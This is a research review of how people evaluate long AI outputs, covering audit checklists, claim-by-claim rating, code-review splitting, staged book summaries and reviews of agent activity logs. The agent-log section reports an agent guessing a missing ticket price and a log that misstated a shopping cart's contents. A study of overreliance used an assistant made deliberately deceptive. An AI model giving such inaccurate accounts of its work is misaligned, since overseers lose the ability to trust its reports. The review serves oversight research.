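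Nine participants also received a 20-item checklist that they were free to ignore. Five never referred to it, and one read it at the start but then did not use it. The other three used it near the end to make sure they had not forgotten anything. The checklist made no significant difference to how many documents participants read or how many risks they identified.

The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that a checklist makes auditors stop early. But a compulsory checklist might have more influence, especially in a real audit. An auditor who may have to defend a decision later has more reason to rely on an official list than these participants did.

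The recordings contain weak indirect evidence that using a list leads auditors to read less. White and Harding estimated that participants spent three quarters of their reasoning building a mental picture of the company and looking for contradictions, and about a tenth looking for items on a mental list. Participants who relied more on a mental list tended to read fewer documents (a correlation of −0.50). However, there were only 20 participants, the correlation may have other causes, and a mental list is different from one on paper.

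Building a mental picture was associated with finding more risks (a correlation of 0.45). But in a comparison of two groups of participants, the group that used this approach more found slightly fewer risks on average, so the evidence is mixed.

Forms that already contain answers may be riskier than blank ones. Auditors often start with documents from the previous year's audit, and *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports that doing so can make their risk assessments less accurate. A checklist that an AI has filled in for the rater could cause a similar problem.

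One precaution is to return to the question later. Brasel, Hatfield and colleagues (2019) found that auditors became more sceptical when they revisited their assessment of fraud risk. Being more sceptical does not always make an assessment more accurate, but it would counteract the reassurance of a completed form.

### A defence of checklists

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, dispute the conclusion that checklists are dysfunctional. They argue that some of the criticism applies only when a single auditor completes a generic list and then combines the answers using personal judgment. After reviewing research in auditing and other fields, they recommend better ways to design and apply checklists.

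Boritz and Timoshenko recommend adapting the checklist to the client and the task. In *Reflecting on Whether Checklists Can Tick the Box for Cloud Security*, Duncan and Whittington adapt Boritz and Timoshenko's framework and distinguish checking compliance with a rule from diagnosing a problem. "Does the report cite a source for this figure?" checks compliance, while "Why do these two figures disagree?" helps diagnose a problem. A checklist designed for compliance may be of little use for diagnosis.

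Removing irrelevant items should also reduce dilution. But adapting a checklist may help less than expected, since even the short, relevant list in the security experiment did not do significantly better than a plain instruction.

Boritz and Timoshenko also recommend a formal method for combining the answers. For example, researchers could use past audits to estimate how strongly each red flag predicts fraud, weight it accordingly, and add up the weights of the flags an auditor finds. The auditor would still look for the flags but would no longer have to judge how strongly they suggest fraud when taken together.

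In a 1997 experiment by Eining, Jones and Loebbecke, auditors with a checklist assessed the probability of fraud no better than those without one. Duncan and Whittington report that a statistical model worked better than the checklist, and that an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge, worked best.

However, the formula has to weight the items well. Duncan and Whittington describe a study of medical exams in which trainee doctors outscored consultants on a checklist, but consultants did best on a broader rating scale. The checklist apparently gave too little credit for expertise. Finding suitable weights for AI outputs would require many examples with known errors, and the weights might become outdated as models change.

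### Stories in place of lists

A checklist presents warning signs separately, while a story can show how they fit together. In *Fraud Risk Assessment*, Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022) summarise their research on using fraud stories instead of checklists. Each story was a one-page account of the main facts in an SEC enforcement case.

*Effects of Stories and Checklist Decision Aids on Knowledge Structure Development* compared stories with traditional checklists in two experiments. In the first, novices read either stories or checklists, and those who read stories organised their knowledge of fraud more like experts did. In the second, practising auditors who read stories made judgments closer to those of experts than auditors who used checklists did. One of the participating Big Four firms later changed its fraud training because of the research.

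Similarity to experts is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer, but the two can differ. A story could also make people too alert to the kind of fraud it describes. Training for raters could use several short accounts of AI reports that misled earlier reviewers, each explaining what the error was, why it looked convincing and what exposed it.

Stories may work because they encourage people to connect facts, and a direct prompt can do this too. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* found that auditors identified more fraud risks when they had to link the warning signs to managers' goals.

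Even a brief explanation can help. In *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, auditors read chief executives' statements to investors. They judged fraudulent companies less accurately than honest ones unless they had been told about one sign of deception, evidence of inner conflict in the way a person speaks.

### Using aids in groups

Auditors normally work in teams, so experiments on individuals may underestimate how well checklists work in practice. *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) compared groups and individuals, with and without a list of fraud risk factors. Groups that had the list made better decisions, even though they relied on it less.

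Discussion may explain part of this. Carpenter (2007) found that teams of auditors had fewer ideas overall about possible fraud than their members had produced separately, but more good ones. Teams also rated the risk higher after the discussion than the individuals had before it, especially when fraud was present. The checklists had the opposite effect in the experiments by Pincus and by Asare and Wright.

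Who is in the group seems to matter too. McAllister, Blay and Kadous (2020) compared groups with different numbers of naturally sceptical people. Groups with a minority of sceptics had more ideas about fraud than groups with none, but groups with a majority of sceptics did not.

Three raters who discuss a report for an hour use three hours of working time, plus the time each needs to read it. Discussion also makes their verdicts less independent, so agreement afterwards is weaker evidence that they are right. Raters can preserve some of that evidence by recording their own verdicts before they talk.

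### Splitting up the judgment

Auditors can also divide an overall judgment into smaller ones, but this doesn't always help. Auditing standards recommend separate assessments of how likely a risk is and how much damage it could do. In *The Influence of Judgment Decomposition on Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments*, Simon, Smith and Zimbelman (2018) found that auditors who made separate assessments were less concerned about high-risk frauds than those who made a single overall assessment.

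A more recent experiment combined separate judgments with note-taking. Backof, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Can combining judgment decomposition and notetaking improve group auditors' sensitivity*, had 88 audit partners and managers plan the audit of a company made up of several businesses. In such audits, auditors have often overlooked qualitative risks, which are harder to express in numbers than risks such as the size of a subsidiary.

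Auditors who took notes and judged the risks in parts were better at identifying qualitative risks and planning how to deal with them than auditors who made overall judgments. They responded to the numerical risks as well as before. The method combined note-taking with judging in parts, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

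## Is a long output judged better in small parts?

The auditors in those experiments divided one judgment into several, with mixed results. Raters can also divide the output itself and judge it one sentence or claim at a time. A rater checking only whether a single claim is true doesn't need to keep the rest of a 60-page report in mind.

### How fine-grained rating works

First, someone divides the text into units. "The bridge opened in 1932, cost £4 million and replaced a ferry" is one sentence but three claims. If only the cost is wrong, a rater who must accept or reject the whole sentence will either pass an error or reject two correct claims. The rater then compares each unit with the source and decides whether the source supports it. Finally, software or a person adds up the verdicts, most simply as an average:

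score = supported units ÷ units judged

Suppose a short AI report makes 20 claims and its sources support 17 of them. The score is 17 ÷ 20, or 85%.

To save time, a project might have the rater judge only 10 of the claims, chosen at random. The score then depends on how many of the three unsupported claims are in the sample.

| Unsupported claims in the sample | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
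| 0 | 100% | 11% |
| 1 | 90% | 39% |
| 2 | 80% | 39% |
| 3 | 70% | 11% |

The average over many samples is 85%, so sampling doesn't bias the score. But even if the rater makes no mistakes, the score from a single sample will be wrong by at least 5 points, and about one time in five it will be wrong by 15.

Precision depends more on the number of claims judged than on the share of the text they cover. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between a sample's score and the true score. If a report has 200 claims and 85% are supported, the standard error is about 8 points for a sample of 20 claims, 4 points for 50 and 2.5 points for 100.

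Checking a sample of claims works better for comparing AI systems than for approving a single output. Across hundreds of outputs, scores that are too high and too low largely cancel out. But if a report of 200 claims contains one dangerous error, a rater who judges a random half of them has a 50% chance of not checking it. A random sample of eight claims would include it only 4% of the time. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study chose central claims instead of random ones, which helps only if the error is in a central claim.

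### The LongEval study

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), the main early study of this method, began with a survey of 162 papers that tested systems on long summaries, meaning those of about 150 words or more. In 73% of the papers, nobody rated any long summaries. Of the 44 papers with human ratings, 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole and six had them judge smaller units. Only 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

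The researchers then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories or biomedical articles. People wrote some of the summaries, but most came from AI systems that are now very old. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words, and the originals were several thousand words long.

Three raters judged how faithful each summary was to its source. For the whole-text ratings, they gave each summary one score, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. For the fine-grained ratings, the researchers divided the summaries into units smaller than a sentence, often clauses, because many sentences contained too much information for one verdict. Three raters gave a yes-or-no verdict on every unit, and the researchers averaged the verdicts.

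| Summaries | Spread between raters, whole-text | Spread between raters, fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, AI prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the raters' scores on a 100-point scale, so a smaller spread means closer agreement. Fine-grained rating reduced the spread by almost half on average.

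Part of this improvement probably comes from how the scores are calculated. When a rater gives 20 small verdicts, a mistake in one direction can cancel out a mistake in the other, but any disagreement on a five-point scale is at least 20 points out of 100. For the stories, the whole-text scores also came from an earlier project with different raters.

When raters agree more closely, a project needs fewer summaries to tell which of two systems is better. Fine-grained and whole-summary ratings generally ranked the systems in the same order. But Krishna and colleagues had no correct scores to compare the ratings with, so the fine-grained raters' closer agreement doesn't show that they were right more often.

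### Judging only some of the units

Krishna and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if each rater had judged only a random half of the units. The ranking of the summaries would have been similar to the ranking from all the units (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order), but the spread between raters would have been 30% to 40% larger. For the biomedical articles, judging 30% of the units or fewer would have given a larger spread than rating whole texts.

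These figures make partial rating look somewhat better than it is. The half sample is part of the full set, so the two scores would be correlated even if the verdicts were random. The samples also came from the ratings of people who had judged every unit. Someone who judges half the units still has to read the source, so the work does not fall by half.

Krishna and colleagues warned that rating only part of a summary might miss problems if the summary has very few errors, but they added that AI summaries at the time had many. Current systems make fewer mistakes in a 200-word text, so the warning is more relevant now.

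### Pointing raters to the right passage in the source

Much of the work in fine-grained rating is finding the part of the source that supports a claim. The same study tested whether highlighted passages, called hints, would help. The researchers planted an error in 50 units from human-written summaries of stories, for example by changing a name or adding a "not", and left another 50 unchanged. Raters judged the units with no hints, with hints from an algorithm, or with hints the researchers chose by hand.

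| Hints | Correct verdicts | Median time per unit | Median time for the first five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by an algorithm | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

The hints did not improve accuracy, though at 93% there was little room to. They saved time only at the start, because after a few units the raters knew the story well enough to find the passages themselves.

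Most of the five raters who had used hints, which highlighted source passages, to check AI-written summaries found them useful only sometimes. The hints worked best for correct claims that closely followed the source's wording. A false claim may have no passage to highlight, so the rater has to search the whole source before rejecting it. Nearly all the raters said they needed to read the whole source first, and they often used keyword searches too.

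Hints may be more useful for research reports. A report can cite 50 different sources, so the rater is often checking a claim against a document they haven't seen before, which is when hints saved the most time in this experiment. But the hints would need to be accurate, and in a separate test the algorithm's top three suggestions contained the right sentence only 61% of the time.

### Which questions suit small units

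Later work suggests that fine-grained rating suits some questions much better than others. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' medical questions. A third of the answers came from physicians and the rest from the AI models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

The physicians judged some answers as a whole. For each of the others, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences individually, with the full answer visible. The table shows their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa.

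| Question | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the patient's question? | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of calculating agreement: on single sentences, or on whole answers after combining the sentence verdicts.

When physicians judged individual sentences, they agreed more about correctness but much less about relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a rater can often check a fact by itself, while relevance depends on how several sentences work together. A sentence explaining how a drug works might be a digression or a necessary step towards the advice in the next paragraph. A missing warning is even harder to judge this way, because it isn't in any sentence.

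The high agreement on correctness should be interpreted with some caution because Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for how common each verdict is. It can be high just because raters call almost everything correct.

Judging an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 for the whole answer. Scores based on three sentences correlated strongly with those based on six. If the time falls in proportion to the number of sentences, judging three would take about as long as judging a whole answer. But these answers were only a few paragraphs long, and three sentences would be a tiny sample of a research report.

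The physicians found whole-answer rating easier and less mentally demanding, but they felt more successful when they judged sentences.

### What raters lose when they divide a text

Raters who judge each claim separately can easily miss contradictions between distant passages, and sampling makes this worse. Krishna and colleagues gave each rater a different random sample in their calculations because this produced more accurate scores. But if a rater judges a random half of the claims, the chance that the sample includes both contradictory claims in a particular pair is only about one in four. With three raters, there is still a 42% chance that none of them judges both.

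Omissions don't lower the score, so an AI system could raise it by making fewer and safer claims. A report can also lack coherence even when every sentence is true, for instance if its recommendation doesn't follow from its evidence. Krishna and colleagues measured only faithfulness to the source and cautioned that their findings may not apply to coherence or to whether a summary includes the important points.

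An ordinary average also gives every unit equal weight. In the example with 20 claims, the score is 85% whether the three unsupported claims are all minor dates or include the main conclusion. Suppose a project instead gives two central claims a weight of 5 each and the other 18 a weight of 1 each, for a total of 28. If all three unsupported claims are minor, the score is 25 ÷ 28, or 89%. If one of them is central, the score is 21 ÷ 28, or 75%.

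A stricter option is to fail the whole output if any unit is wrong. Bologna and colleagues used this rule for correctness in one of their calculations, which makes sense for medical advice. But when reports contain hundreds of claims, almost all of them might fail, and the score would no longer separate good reports from bad ones.

Raters could avoid some of these problems by reading the whole output first, judging the units, and then answering separate questions about contradictions, omissions and the overall argument. This would take longer than either method alone, and none of these studies tested it.

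### Letting people choose the units and AI look for them

Another approach divides up what a good answer should contain instead of the answer itself. Dietz's *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a prototype in which people decide which pieces of information matter, which search researchers call nuggets, and an AI only checks whether each output contains them.

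The expert starts by reading several AI outputs in random order, without knowing which system wrote them. In Dietz's example, one output about the avocado trade mentions that the industry in Mexico has attracted criminal groups. The expert highlights the passage or writes a note about it, and labels the point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.

The AI helps only after that, by rewriting the note as a question it can answer for every output. The expert can see which passages the AI would count as a match and reword the question if it is too broad or narrow.

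The order is meant to prevent over-reliance on the AI, since a busy expert might simply approve the important points if the AI suggested them first. The labels also account for some points mattering more than others. A list of required points lets the AI detect omissions, which sentence-by-sentence rating can't do.

However, the expert finds the points by reading AI outputs, and may overlook something that all the outputs leave out. Matching also shows only that a point is present. It would miss a false claim that nobody thought to list under "avoid", much as the checklist in the study of legal summaries missed facts that weren't on it. Dietz presents no test of whether the tool makes ratings more accurate or saves time.

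### Why AI graders did not benefit from split criteria

Projects can also split the criteria and leave the text whole. Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, tested this with AI graders in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026). In the simplest version, the grader received one rubric and gave one grade. In the split version, another AI first turned the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and an algorithm weighted each one.

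All five models graded less accurately with split criteria than with the single rubric, both on student essays and on how far AI responses had complied with harmful requests. Error here is the average gap between a model's grades and those of human experts, as a share of the grading scale. With split criteria, GPT-4.1's error rose from 13.4% to 13.6% on the essays and from 9.8% to 23.5% on the AI responses.

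This may not apply to people. A large model can take in a whole rubric and a short essay together, so it may not need the criteria split up. In another test, models graded biology answers by checking a list of required items one at a time, which tended to help the weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. Dev and colleagues suspect that smaller models have trouble with many criteria at once, and people often do too. But people also get tired of giving dozens of separate verdicts.

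The poor results may also have come more from how the researchers split the criteria than from splitting in general. They set the weights using AI-written practice examples, which may not have resembled the real material. All the models are now old, and no human graders used the split criteria.

### Splitting mixed code changes

Programmers often put unrelated changes into one pull request, such as a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code. The reviewer then has to work out which lines belong to which change. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) tested whether separating the changes helps.

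The 28 participants were professional developers and graduate students. Everyone reviewed the same two changes to a simple arcade game. One changed how an enemy moves, and the other reorganised a method shared by all the enemies. Together, the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three deliberately planted errors. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two.

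| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). That difference was five comments, and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. One false alarm came from a reviewer of the mixed version who wrongly thought that only one class used a certain method. Screen recordings suggested that people with the mixed version explored the surrounding code less.

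Separating the changes didn't help people find more errors. Both groups understood the purpose of the changes about equally well. But 100 lines may be too few for mixing to cause much trouble, and with 14 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Di Biase and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students did better on review tasks with separated changes, in about the same time.

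Splitting may also slow reviewers down. Participants with two pull requests took longer to find their second error (a median of 375 seconds, compared with 222). This difference wasn't statistically significant either, but it would make sense if people needed time to get used to the second pull request.

AI agents can produce much larger mixed changes than this. Asking an agent to submit unrelated changes separately takes the reviewer almost no effort, so even a modest reduction in false alarms could make it worthwhile.

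### Which file order developers prefer

Even a pull request with a single purpose can involve many files, and most review tools list them alphabetically. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, asked 1,355 developers about this order. Of those who gave an opinion, 10% considered it optimal, 54% considered it suboptimal and the rest were neutral. About 42% followed it anyway. Many others started with the most important files or kept related ones together.

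Developers complained that listing files alphabetically separates code from its tests, so they have to jump back and forth. Some wrote a comment and then found that a later file made it irrelevant. Those who liked the order said it was predictable and made files easy to find. About two thirds of developers wanted to customise the order.

The survey gives weaker evidence about missed errors, partly because people rarely know which bugs they have missed. Rahman and colleagues report that 64% of reviewers were concerned or unsure about whether file order affected their ability to find bugs, but most of these people answered "maybe". Only about 8% said that it had affected them.

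### Whether file order affects detection

The best evidence that position matters comes from an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 developers. According to Rahman and colleagues, participants were 64% less likely to find an error in the last file than in the first, and they spent much less time on the last file.

Reordering the files may only change which errors people miss, not how many, because some file always has to come last. That would still be valuable if the tool put the riskiest files first. Baum and colleagues tested an order that placed related parts together, but their experiment was too small to settle whether it helps.

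In a second paper, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for an effect of file position on missed bugs in 330,343 past pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, the share of files with missed bugs rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

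A file's position correlated very weakly with later bug fixes (0.02), and the correlation was statistically significant only because the dataset is so large. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and they differ from small ones in many other ways. By this measure, more than half of all files had missed bugs, so it probably counts many fixes unrelated to the earlier review.

The number of files was more clearly related to reviewers' comments. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 9%, so ten additional files would lower them by about 60%. This fits the idea that reviewers' attention gets spread thinly, although a reviewer can read a file without commenting on it.

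But smaller pull requests did not have fewer later bug fixes. The rate of later bug fixes was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, about 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context. They don't recommend aiming for ten files, and the data can't show that splitting or combining pull requests would change the number of bugs.

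### Grouping code by what calls what

*CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) presents a tool that divides a code change by which changed functions call each other, instead of by file. It starts with a changed function that no other changed function calls, then shows the functions that one calls, then the functions those call, and so on. The reviewer can follow the program's logic without searching through the files.

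This could reduce how much reviewers have to remember. In 15 pull requests that the researchers examined by hand, reviewers needed to read 110 called functions, 58 of which were in different files from their callers. But the method doesn't suit every change. In a sample of 7,490 pull requests, only about 40% had more than half of their changed functions connected by calls.

Seven developers each reviewed one pull request with the tool and another on GitHub. They used the groups as a table of contents and relied less on searching and scrolling. Some found it confusing that a function could appear in several groups, and one felt that some changes were missing.

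The researchers told participants that the goal was to understand how they made sense of the code, not how many problems they could find, and did not measure errors found. Afterwards, participants summarised the change and explained how they would split it up, with similar results for both tools. The study therefore shows that some developers found their way around the code more easily, but it does not show whether they reviewed it more accurately.

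### Rewriting a program so that people can check it

The most encouraging results for dividing code come from *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People had to repair GPT-4's failed attempts at programming contest problems. An AI rewrote these complicated programs as smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask.

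The researchers wanted the AI to learn which divisions actually help people. They measured the value of a division by adding up the quality of the program over the time someone spent repairing it:

value = ∫ q(t) dt

Here, q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes, and the sum runs over the whole session. Suppose a program passes half of its tests until someone repairs it completely. In a 60-minute session, a repair after 20 minutes gives 0.5 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 50, while a repair after 40 minutes gives 0.5 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 40.

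People repaired versions of the same programs that were divided into parts in different ways, and explained what had helped or hindered them. The researchers gave GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse divisions as examples, along with people's comments. GPT-4 then divided each new program, criticised that division, produced improved versions and chose the one it predicted would help most.

They tested the method on 30 problems with 11 expert programmers and 19 less skilled ones.

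| | Repaired completely, original program | Repaired completely, divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled programmers | 30% | 63% |
| Experts | 57% | 90% |

Less skilled programmers who had the divided programs did about as well as experts who didn't. They also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach the same average share of passed tests. The divided programs helped very little on easy problems. Simpler ways of dividing the programs, such as making every loop and condition its own function, were less effective.

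Dividing an output well sometimes made an omission easier to see. In one program, the AI put two special cases into separate, clearly named functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. Omissions are harder to reveal by splitting a text into sentences, because sentence breaks don't show what the text should contain.

When people compared two divisions without repairing the programs, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4 picked it 78% of the time after seeing the examples. Developers' preferences about file order may be just as unreliable, especially if the developers have never used the alternatives.

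Repairing a program is also different from deciding whether to accept it. Every program in the experiment was wrong, so participants never had to recognise a correct one, and the study did not measure false alarms. Wen and colleagues also did not test the method on errors that people tend to overlook, which are the ones raters most need help with.

The researchers checked that each divided program gave the same results as the original on a set of tests, but rewriting might still have changed how it behaves in other cases. A reviewer who reads only the divided version could then approve the original without seeing an error in it.

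## Can a summary or an activity log stand in for reading the whole output?

If an output is divided into parts, the rater still has to read all of it. A summary saves much more time because it leaves out most of the output, but the rater may then miss most of the errors.

### Errors that never reach the summary

Suppose a report makes 200 statements, 10 of them wrong, and a summary keeps 40 of the 200. If errors are as common in the summary as in the rest of the report, the summary will contain about two. A rater who reads only the summary and recognises both errors has found 2 of the report's 10, a sensitivity of 20%. If the 40 statements were chosen at random, about one summary in ten would contain no errors.

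Summaries favour the main claims, so an error in the conclusion is more likely to appear in the summary than an error in a detail. But they tend to leave out the calculations, exceptions and sources that a rater would need to recognise the error. An AI summariser may also hide problems. If a report gives a company's revenue as $4 million on page 3 and $6 million on page 40, a summary that includes only one of the figures hides the contradiction.

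Summarisers also make mistakes, and a rater may blame the report for them. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) points out that readers can't notice all such mistakes unless they also read the whole original. One alternative it describes is to change how the original text looks so that people can skim it faster, which at least leaves every statement visible.

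Summaries are more useful for finding flaws in the overall structure. A one-page summary of a 60-page report might make it obvious that the report recommends a national policy because of a trial in one town, or that it answers only half the question. A summary can also help a rater decide which chapters to read closely. The rater still has to check any suspected flaw against the report itself, since the summariser may have left out the chapter that answers the other half of the question.

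Some people are willing to rely on AI summaries without checking them. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature, and 22 of its 63 participants rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at 4 or 5 after briefly using the tool. The average was about 3. These ratings reflect attitudes, and people may check more or less than their ratings suggest.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant, which began giving some of them wrong answers without warning in the last round. Those who had not watched the relevant part of the video then got only about 20% of the questions right, but they were as confident as before. This is an extreme case because the researchers made the assistant deceptive on purpose, but a rater who hasn't read the output similarly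 has nothing to compare the summary with.

### Summarising a book in stages

OpenAI made an early attempt to have people judge AI work on texts they had not read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, a now very old language model, to summarise whole books, mostly novels.

Software first cut each book into passages, about 200 on average, and the model summarised each one. The software then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until a single summary of the book remained, usually after four rounds.

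Raters compared alternative summaries from different rounds. In the first round, they read the original passage. In later rounds, they read only the earlier summaries that the model had worked from, and were told to judge the new summary against those, not the book. This saved a lot of time. Reading a whole book took a rater more than 12 hours, and writing a summary of it took over an hour more. Together, that was over 50 times as long as one of the staged tasks.

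The drawback is that errors can carry over from one round of summaries to the next unnoticed. Suppose 95% of the statements in each round are faithful to the text being summarised. Raters in every round would see work that is 95% accurate. But after four rounds, only about 81% of the statements in the final summary would be faithful to the book (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

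Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks for a character's hand, which the rest of the chapter shows to be an invitation to dance. The model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater who knows only the passage could easily make the same mistake, and a rater in the next round would see a marriage proposal and have no reason to doubt it.

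Wu and colleagues tested the final summaries by having two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and score the AI's summaries of it. The scores were significantly lower than those for any individual stage, which the researchers attribute to accumulated errors. Raters also agreed less with each other when they had to work from less coherent summaries.

A summary can lose important information even if nobody makes a mistake. A novel may show growing resentment through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Similarly, a summary of an AI research report could leave out a dozen small caveats from different chapters that together undermine the conclusion.

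Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters consult the original text might have helped when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They did not do so, partly because their models could take in only short texts and partly because it would have made the raters' job harder. The stages did help with checking, because a person could trace an isolated claim in the final summary back through the earlier ones to the passage it came from.

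### Logs of what an AI agent did

AI agents that browse the web or run code often log their steps, and a reviewer might hope to check the log instead of repeating the work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

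In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they wanted. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

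The log was sometimes wrong. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error, because it showed only in the browser.

Participants found the log long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or investigated further only if something in it seemed odd. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

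For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another was a short text explaining the answer, with links to screenshots. The third was a specification, which listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would not bring guests. Participants could still open the full log.

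| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification but took longest with it. Each display had its own three questions, so some of the differences may be due to how hard the questions were. The times also include thinking aloud.

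Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the plan much more clearly than the misreading. The specification, by contrast, didn't show the order of events, and some participants felt lost without it and went back to the full log more often.

The final interface therefore showed the specification next to the full log, and clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had a flexible limit of five minutes per answer.

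| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when the participant recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the participant accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so sensitivity did not improve. Both extra correct verdicts came from accepting right answers.

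Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster, though with so few people this could be chance. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is more worrying, because someone who feels sure has less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

One likely cause is that the interface repeated the agent's own account. If the log wrongly marked a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick next to that requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence, much as documents from a previous audit can mislead auditors who start from them.

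The test may have underestimated the effect on accuracy, since participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. But the researchers prepared the specifications by hand, and automatically generated ones might contain more mistakes.

Every participant felt at least once that the agent had not been thorough enough. An activity log does little to help reviewers judge thoroughness, because it doesn't show which better sources the agent never opened. For a research report, a log might be more useful if it also listed searches that found nothing and sources the agent rejected.

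### Descriptions of code changes

A pull request's description is a summary that the reviewer normally sees before the code. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions that five AI agents wrote for 33,596 GitHub pull requests, and how people responded.

OpenAI's Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists. Developers merged 83% of its pull requests, and the median time to merge or close one was about a minute. GitHub Copilot wrote long descriptions with many code blocks. Its pull requests received the most comments, but developers merged only 43% of the pull requests, and the median time to merge or close one was 13 hours.

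Among the five agents, those that wrote more structured descriptions tended to get faster responses and decisions. But the data are observational, and Watanabe and colleagues caution that the agents with clearer descriptions may also have made simpler changes or written better code. Codex's changes were in fact smaller. With only five agents, almost any other difference between them could explain the pattern.

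Speed is also a poor sign of a good review. Few changes can be reviewed properly in a minute, so developers had either checked the code before opening the pull request or hardly checked it. A clear description could make careless approval easier, especially if it is one of the few that misstate what the agent changed. Researchers could settle this by planting errors in code, giving reviewers the same code with different descriptions, and counting the errors they find.

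In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven employees of WirelessCar, a company in Sweden, and several hoped that AI could summarise complex code changes. The interviewees complained that large pull requests went unreviewed for a long time, partly because people were afraid to take them on, and that descriptions often failed to explain why a change was necessary.

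The researchers then built an AI assistant, and ten developers used it to review two of the company's pull requests. For one, the assistant began with an overview of the change and a list of possible problems, while for the other it only answered questions.

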